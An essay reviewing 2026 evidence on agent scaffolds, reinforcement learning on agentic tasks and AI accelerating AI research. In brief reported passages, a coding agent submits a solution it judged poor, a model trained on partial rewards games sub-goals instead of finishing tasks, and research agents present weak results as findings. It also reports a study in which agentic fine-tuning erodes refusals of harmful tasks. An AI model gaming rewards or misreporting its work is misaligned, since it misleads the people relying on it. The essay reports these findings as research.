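METR usually measures time horizons with two fairly simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and some people doubt the results because companies have worked hard on better scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The software then carries out only the best-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start extra agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions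 than METR's scaffolds do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for either product. METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results to see how much they depended on chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex may be slightly worse, but neither difference is statistically significant.

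Some of the failures came from running the products without a user. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A programmer checking the work would have caught that, so Claude Code may help its customers more than it helps on METR's tasks.

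METR also tested whether Claude Code was held back by a limit on how much text it could work with, but quadrupling that limit barely changed the horizon. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained specially for Codex might have done better, but METR doubts that it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would equal less than four months of progress at the recent pace.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions, gave a very different result. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test, and OpenAI found that much of the problem was memory. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and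 some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output, when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) includes ARC Prize's later figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

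| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 99.9% score with which OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra needed both a better model and better memory, although the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the software. With the same two kinds of help, the older model, Sol, reached only 38.3%. On the standard setup, the official score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% therefore combines the effects of the new model and the new memory.

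Longer thinking made up for some of the lost memory. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapted one, while at maximum effort it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. But with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2% with the standard setup, which is higher than its score at low effort. Perhaps deleting a model's reasoning does less harm when the model doesn't reason in private.

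OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them the same way in its products, so the adapted setup mostly restored the conditions the model was trained in. METR's scaffolds already gave the model its tools and a usable record of its work, which would explain why more elaborate software added so little. A scaffold makes a large difference when it supplies something the model needs but would otherwise lack, such as memory, a way to run code, or a chance to correct a mistake.

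In response to OpenAI's results, ARC Prize said that a standard approach without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to keep the plain setup, which is better for ranking models from different companies, although the adapted setup is closer to what a customer gets.

Models can also now write some of the tools that a programmer would have had to put into the scaffold in 2023. In another setup, Astra could run code and built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would move, then checked the programs' predictions against the game.

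Outside researchers can therefore contribute less than they could in 2023, when better agent software more than doubled GPT-4's score on WebArena. METR's comparison covers only two models, but its earlier tests with several others also found no major improvement. For software tasks at least, the easy gains from scaffolds seem to be mostly gone, and having many more people write them would probably not change the pace of progress much.

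### Training on 1,700 coding tasks

Extra training changes the model itself, so it could help with tasks and software the model has never seen. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) tested this with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion parameters that was already good at programming. The study used 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000, the model had to make a requested change to a real code project, and in the other 700 it had to produce a result in a command-line environment.

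Hidden tests graded every attempt. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything in the project that had worked before. Mehta and colleagues trained the model for about one pass through the whole set, then compared it with the original on six outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
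|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores rose, but several of the gains are uncertain on their own. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so its 20-point gain means the model solved five tasks instead of one. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revised version of Terminal-Bench 3, so their results are not independent evidence. Mehta and colleagues combined the results, counting that pair once, and estimated a gain of 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11. The overall improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

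All three researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data and supplied the tasks, so the company benefits when such training looks effective. To guard against misleading results, they chose in advance which version of the trained model to test and tuned no settings on the benchmarks. They had also collected the training tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out. But they ran the training only once, and scores can also differ between testers. For example, the untrained model scored 31.0% on DeepSWE's public leaderboard and 26.5% in Surge AI's own test with the same harness.

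The improvement carried over to agent software that the model had not used in training. Scores rose by more than 14 points on both SWE-Marathon, which used Claude Code, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which used a harness called Terminus 2.

On DeepSWE, the untrained model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the instructions asked and passed every test. In another task, it had to write a program to decompress files without having a compressor to test it with. It wrote a compressor first, made its own test files, and checked that they were unchanged after being compressed and decompressed.

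Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned better habits for finishing work, more than new facts about programming. That is plausible, and it would explain why a fairly small amount of training helped with so many different programs. However, they looked mostly at tasks where the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, which are the cases most likely to show good habits. All six benchmarks also test coding or command-line work, so they wouldn't detect whether the trained model became worse at other tasks, such as writing essays or explaining history.

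*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar gain from a different source of tasks. The team started with public records of agents working on computers. These records show which files an agent read and changed, so a program can restore the files to their earlier state. Another agent then fills in whatever is missing. This produces a working environment where researchers can set new tasks, and the team made 37,300 of them.

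A teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved the new tasks, and a smaller Qwen model learned from its successful solutions. The smaller model gained 11.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but that benchmark is fairly similar to the training tasks, and some of the gain may come from imitating the teacher. The method matters for the pace of progress because any job an agent does can leave a record that developers later turn into training material. Wide use of agents would then make the next ones easier to train, a form of the momentum that Christiano doubted.

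### Training on office work

If training a model on one kind of work also improves it at other kinds, an emphasis on agents will change the direction of progress less than you would expect from the list of training tasks. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, such as comparing contracts, repairing spreadsheets and planning schedules. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

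On 731 tasks, that is an increase from about 150 solved to about 192. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved, a fair amount of loss that the average doesn't show. If training had made no difference and each of these roughly 112 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split of 77 to 35 would be very unlikely.

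The way the model worked on code changed too:

| Behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Information read that it had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |

In the examples from both office work and programming, the trained model made more useful checks than the original model. In one library task, the original model copied 44 books from a catalogue, checked the copy against itself and reported the task complete. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and found 347 relevant entries in both. In a programming task, the original model moved some functions and checked only that they existed in their new place. The trained model searched for other parts of the project that still used the old functions.

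This result also comes from Surge AI, and the office tasks may not fully explain it. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, which may be how it learned to run tests. A companion paper by Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, also reports that the training categories included command-line work, which is closer to programming than spreadsheet work is.

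The companion paper reports gains on all five outside benchmarks it covers. The smallest gain was 2.8 points, on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. Scores fell slightly on two parts of a function-calling test, one of which measures hallucination.

Nobody trained the same model on an equal amount of coding work for comparison. Kimi K2.7 Code gained 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro from 1,700 coding and terminal tasks, while the Qwen model gained 5.8 from 363 office tasks. But Kimi started at 60.1% and Qwen at 20.5%, so Qwen may have gained more because it had more easy mistakes left to correct, rather than because office tasks teach programming better than coding tasks do.

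### Training in a single environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Meta researchers Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found a much less encouraging result with a smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained it in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, a simulated shop; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target; ALFWorld, which simulates household chores; and SciWorld, which simulates laboratory experiments.

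The model always improved where it practised, often enormously. Elsewhere, its success rate fell in 16 of 18 tests and rose slightly in the other two. The clearest comparison starts from a model that had already seen demonstrations from three of the environments:

| Practised in | Gain there, in points | Average change in the other three | Average characters per screen of text |
|---|---|---|---|
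| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 |

A loss of 6.7 points is large for a model that initially scored between 14% and 38% in those environments. In another version of the experiment, the model first learned to use WebShop. Training it on household chores then cut its WebShop success rate by more than half, from 34.4% to 15.2%.

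Liu and colleagues looked for features of a training environment that limit the damage. Training in Sokoban and SciWorld, where the model had to plan many steps ahead and read a lot of text at each step, did less harm. Realism didn't seem to matter, since ALFWorld's realistic household chores did more harm than Sokoban's abstract grid. A model that has to search through a long description may learn to find relevant information, while one that sees only a short list of objects can memorise what to do with each one.

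Four environments can't establish such a pattern, because they differ in many other ways. So Liu and colleagues changed the amount of text directly. During training, they added irrelevant details to about half of the attempts, such as that a wall was blue or that a monitor showed a shopping page, without changing the task or its reward. This raised the average success rate outside the training environment in all six comparisons, a relative increase of roughly 6% to 33%. But it didn't prevent the losses. The shop score that had fallen to 15.2% recovered only to 23.8%.

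In some cases, written reasoning protected other skills more strongly. The model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks after practising household chores with step-by-step reasoning, but on only 1.0% after practising without it. It still became very good at the chores without reasoning, so it can apparently learn habits that work only in the environment where it practised. However, turning reasoning off sometimes improved the Sokoban score.

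Training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning improved performance in the environments the demonstrations covered, but made performance in other environments more likely to decline. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, a model trained without demonstrations still scored about 13% in Sokoban. The Sokoban score of a model trained on demonstrations from the other three environments fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. A broad mixture of training material is therefore safer for a company than a large amount of one kind.

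### Why the results differ

One obvious difference is model size, and larger models may have more room to learn something new without overwriting what they know. But only about 10 billion of the Qwen model's 122 billion parameters are active at a time, which is close to Llama's 8 billion. Qwen therefore counts as much larger only if stored knowledge matters more here than active computation.

The tasks differ more clearly in variety. The office tasks came from 27 categories and used many tools, so a trick that worked with one spreadsheet program helped with few tasks. In Liu's experiments, one set of tricks could help at every step. Liu's model also had far more repetition, with about 19,000 attempts in the same environment, at least for ALFWorld and WebShop. The Qwen model went through its 363 tasks once, with eight attempts at each, or about 2,900 attempts in total.

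One result from the office experiment supports this explanation. When Mehta and colleagues trained the model on the same 363 tasks for a second and third pass, it stopped improving and then got worse. They suspect it had begun to fit those tasks too closely. Training on more kinds of tasks might still improve the model.

Surge AI also trained only a small add-on to each model, a method that earlier research found to cause less forgetting than retraining the whole model. Careful checking helps on almost all of its benchmarks, whereas pushing a box in Sokoban has little in common with choosing a product in a shop. An experiment that trained the same model on either one environment or thirty, with the same number of attempts, would separate the effect of variety from the other explanations, but none of these papers includes one.

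The evidence therefore suggests that training a strong model on many kinds of computer work produces fairly broad gains, while training a small model for one job produces narrow ones. Leading laboratories are closer to the first case because they buy many different environments, so their agent training should improve computer work well beyond the tasks they buy. The experiments did not test scientific judgement or good writing, so they give no reason to expect similar gains there.

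### Why learning favours tasks within reach

Even with a large and varied collection of environments, a model doesn't learn equally from every task. The common form of reinforcement learning used in these experiments compares a model's several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

Suppose each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $q$, and the grader gives only a pass or a fail. The group teaches nothing if every attempt passes or every attempt fails:

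$$P(\text{nothing learned}) = q^G + (1-q)^G$$

With eight attempts and a 10% chance of success, that probability is $0.1^8 + 0.9^8$, or about 43%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

A better starting model makes this kind of training much more productive. If a new model raises the success rate on a set of tasks from 1% to 10%, the share of useful groups rises from 8% to 57%, about seven times as many for the same number of attempts. Universe failed in 2016 because of a more severe form of the same problem, which is that successful attempts are too rare. Progress in pretraining and progress in agent training therefore can't be neatly separated, since pretraining determines how much agent training can achieve.

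Tasks also stop being useful when they become too easy. Once a model passes a task 99% of the time, eight attempts at it will usually all succeed and give the developer no useful information. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks, which is one reason for the market in training environments.

More attempts would help with hard tasks, but they would use more compute. At a 1% success rate, a model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Giving partial credit often takes less compute. If eight attempts at a coding task all fail, but some deliver three of twelve requested features and others deliver nine, the training program can still give the attempts with nine features a higher reward.

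In a trial for the office experiment, the Qwen model had four attempts per task and fully completed only 16.8% of the tasks even once. With partial credit and a small reward for effort, it earned some reward on 82.7% of them. The effort reward gave up to 0.4 out of 1 for using tools and finishing normally when the work itself scored below half. Some of the model's improvement on other benchmarks may reflect a greater tendency to keep trying.

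Rewarding unfinished work can also backfire. In an earlier version, the researchers rewarded separate stretches of an attempt, and the model learned to do well on those stretches instead of completing the task. In the coding experiment, a model gets a zero for breaking existing features, which guards against a similar problem. Otherwise, it could earn credit for eleven new features while ruining the program.

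Partial credit extends training to harder tasks, but somebody must still divide each task into parts that a grader can check. This is fairly easy for a program with twelve requested features but much harder for choosing a research question. Researchers have begun using lists of criteria written by experts to train models on open-ended answers, so the set of tasks that can be graded isn't fixed. For now, partial credit steers progress towards work that people can specify in detail and that models can already partly do.

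### A side effect on refusals

Most examples of agent work show an agent doing what someone asks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that training on such examples can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even if the examples are harmless. They trained three small open models on web browsing and, separately, on writing code. They also trained two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on code. Then they gave each model harmful tasks, such as sharing files illegally or deleting important system files.

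| Model | Training | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
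| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, and refusals fell in six of the eight cases. The two exceptions were increases on the web test that were small in absolute terms. Of its 63 harmful tasks, GLM went from refusing two to refusing three, and Qwen from two to eight.

Greater skill explains part of the rise in completed harmful tasks. Before training, the three open models succeeded on only 2% to 5% of ordinary web tasks, so they lacked the skill to complete many harmful ones. Qwen refused more often after web training but completed four times as many harmful tasks, so its increase probably came from greater skill. Llama's result is more worrying because it became more skilled and its refusals fell from 20 to 5.

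These models learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning. Leading developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and could do some of that training after the agent training or mix the two. The finding fits Liu and colleagues' results, in which demonstrations protected the skills they covered and left others more exposed. Examples of an agent refusing harmful work might protect refusals in the same way, though this is a guess.

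Hahm and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no further training. The untrained Llama model always began its refusals of harmful web tasks with "I cannot", but after training it rarely began its answers that way. Forcing the trained web agent to start with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful task, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

They therefore searched for a better opening. In each of 20 rounds, a language model proposed five openings, and a program scored each one by how well the agent did ordinary tasks and how often it refused harmful ones. The best opening raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 points for coding agents. Success on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.8 points on average.

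That is a large improvement from a small change, but the agents still fail to refuse many harmful tasks. With the new opening, the Llama coding agent refused 35.6% of harmful tasks and Gemini refused 69.5%. Adding a separate safety filter raised these figures to 39.1% and 80.8%. The opening is also easy to leave out, so it offers no protection against someone who downloads an open model to get help with a crime.

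## Evidence that agents speed up AI research itself

Much of AI research is programming, so a developer with a better coding agent can build its next model faster, and that model may be an even better agent. Most AI products don't feed back into research this way. A better video generator, for example, brings in revenue but hardly helps anyone train its successor. An emphasis on agents could therefore raise the pace of progress where an equal emphasis on something else would not.

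### The loop and its main brake

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages of AI research: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. For example, to test whether a model would learn more from the same text in a different order, a team has to choose that idea over many others, write the code, prepare the data, restart whatever crashes, and work out whether a small gain is due to chance. Coding agents help most with writing the code, so if they don't also improve the choice of ideas, the team may just test bad ideas faster.

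How far the loop can go depends on the strength of the feedback. If a 10% improvement in models speeds up research enough to bring a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total approaches 20% and the acceleration fades. If the first 10% instead brought a further 12%, each round would be larger than the last. Two METR researchers call this second case "self-sustaining acceleration" in a July note on a paper they wrote with seven other economists (METR, 2026). They consider the most uncertain link to be how much model improvements speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

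The main brake is computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Agents can multiply research labour $L$ without adding any computing power $K$ for experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. With equal weights on labour and compute,

$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

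At $\sigma = 1$ this is the earlier formula, $\sqrt{L \times K}$. The weights are again invented, but the table shows how much the result depends on $\sigma$ when compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

How much agents can speed up AI research depends partly on how easily their labour can replace computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double research output without more chips. If it is 2, a company with enough agents could make substantial progress on the chips it already has. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI,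 DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two versions of its model gave conflicting results, and the data end before agents did much research.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence that the loop has started is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

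METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

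Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They based this partly on evidence that isn't public.

The scores for unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump at Claude Mythos, and Mowshowitz says they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the following year look faster than it was. Its benchmarks are also close to saturation.

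METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but other explanations besides AI remain. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic staff did not agree on AI's share.

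### What 80% of a doubling means

A doubling adds 100% to the old pace. If the causes simply add up, AI's share adds 80%:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8$$

Causes of faster research often multiply, however. If hiring lets a team run 10% more experiments and agents make every experiment 50% quicker to set up, the team gains from both at once. In that case 80% is a share of the logarithm of the speed-up, and AI's part is

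$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

The other causes contribute a factor of $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$, and the two factors multiply to 2. Adding instead of multiplying would matter little compared with the uncertainty about the total.

| Total pace, relative to before | AI's part if shares add | AI's part if shares multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
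| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The 80% figure is a guess, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. They covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help its competitors speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw all of it.

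Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less cautious in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

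### Trials, lines of code and staff surveys

METR's assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, whereas a randomised trial can compare work done with and without AI over the same period. METR ran such a trial in early 2025, randomly choosing which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) recalls that it had slowed them down by about 20%.

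METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did make developers materially faster. But the method had become less reliable, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up and didn't want to do by hand. If AI halves the time for only five of a developer's ten tasks and the developer withholds those five, the trial shows no effect. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is a less useful measure of their speed. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the measured one.

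Output is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa tried to work out what it does imply. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time on code, and code output has risen by a factor $M$, a standard economic model gives a researcher's total gain as

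$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Kwa's estimate hardly changes if code and other work can replace each other more or less easily than the model assumes. It is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is equally bloated, the true increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Agents also write things that nobody would have bothered to write before. At METR, these have included a web page for viewing long agent runs and a complete second version of a project's statistics, made for a single check.

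Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the gain from coding agents, and notes that others at METR disagree. Even the higher figure of 2.8 would not double the pace of research. Using a formula from Greenblatt, in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, Kwa gets

$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77$$

A doubling would need researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

Staff have claimed gains larger than that. Anthropic's survey in March 2026 produced a median productivity multiplier of 4, and informal emoji polls on Slack in October averaged about 12. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a multiplier of 4 means the company would be just as well off without AI if its staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought this very unlikely to be true.

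Self-reported speedups can mislead partly because the value AI adds to the work matters more than the time it saves. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days has saved a lot of time on something the project barely needed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value in early 2026. The median reported gain in speed was threefold, while the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to examine the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

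METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in February to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. So surveys of this kind have been criticised both for exaggerating what AI does and for being too weak to rule anything out.

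### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, lets outsiders compare people and agents on the same research task. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. The training runs are much smaller than commercial ones, but at least one of the contest's inventions, a training method called Muon, has been used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

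METR (2026) classified every record by how original the idea was. The official history credits four of them jointly to an AI agent and a person. All four were real improvements, but none was a deep idea. One agent found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, since most human records were also shallow or moderate. Together, those records produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Nobody knows how many failed attempts came before the four successes, or how much the human partners contributed.

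METR then ran agents itself and measured the cost. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes people around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same amount. The agent is better value only below that budget. Across six runs starting from the March 2026 record, the horizons were between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up in a second test. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements but then stopped finding more.

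METR compares this to picking apples. The agent picks from the lower branches faster than a person but can't reach the higher ones, so sending it back to the same tree brings down few more apples. That would explain why a company can't double its progress by running the agent twice.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which illustrates how limited compute can slow research, although METR thinks its software used chips inefficiently. METR concluded that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up this contest. The runs provide little evidence about researchers working with agents, which is how Anthropic's staff mostly use them. A separate 2026 project by the company Prime Intellect, however, reported that agents beat its human baseline using a large automated search.

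### Choosing what to study

Progress in training a model faster can be scored, but much of research has no score to improve, and agents did badly at that kind of work in a test published in August 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who had written the two papers graded what it wrote.

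The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the human authors', but then tested them on small hand-made or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out design faults, the agents added caveats and continued. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their money unspent, so they were not limited by time or money.

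A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software had much the same result. Still, two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. Acceptance at a leading conference is also a high bar, and conference organisers have found that a second committee would reject about half of accepted papers.

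AI does better when the choice is narrower. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts. But those systems were given both ideas and the measure of success, whereas the agents that were given six days had to decide what would count as an answer and recognize when they hadn't found one.

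Choosing experiments better would speed up progress more than another gain in coding, because it would ease the limit that compute places on research. If a laboratory could learn as much from half the experiments, it would in effect double its compute for experiments. With labour and compute weighted equally, that alone would raise research output by about 40% ($\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$).

In the July note, economists list narrow gains among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, or at research and development, without improving as much elsewhere. If agents only made writing training code ten times faster, the team would end up waiting on another stage, such as choosing questions or getting data. A speed-up across every stage would avoid this bottleneck. The results of Kirgis and colleagues look like a narrow speed-up, since their agents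 did all the engineering but couldn't answer the research questions. The economists did not find the evidence for any of the limits overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How forecasters responded

METR's assessment surprised many professional AI forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5.

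Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the doubling in the rate of progress to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods, and AI has sped up only the improvement of methods. If each normally provides half of progress, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total rate, because $0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2$. If methods provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

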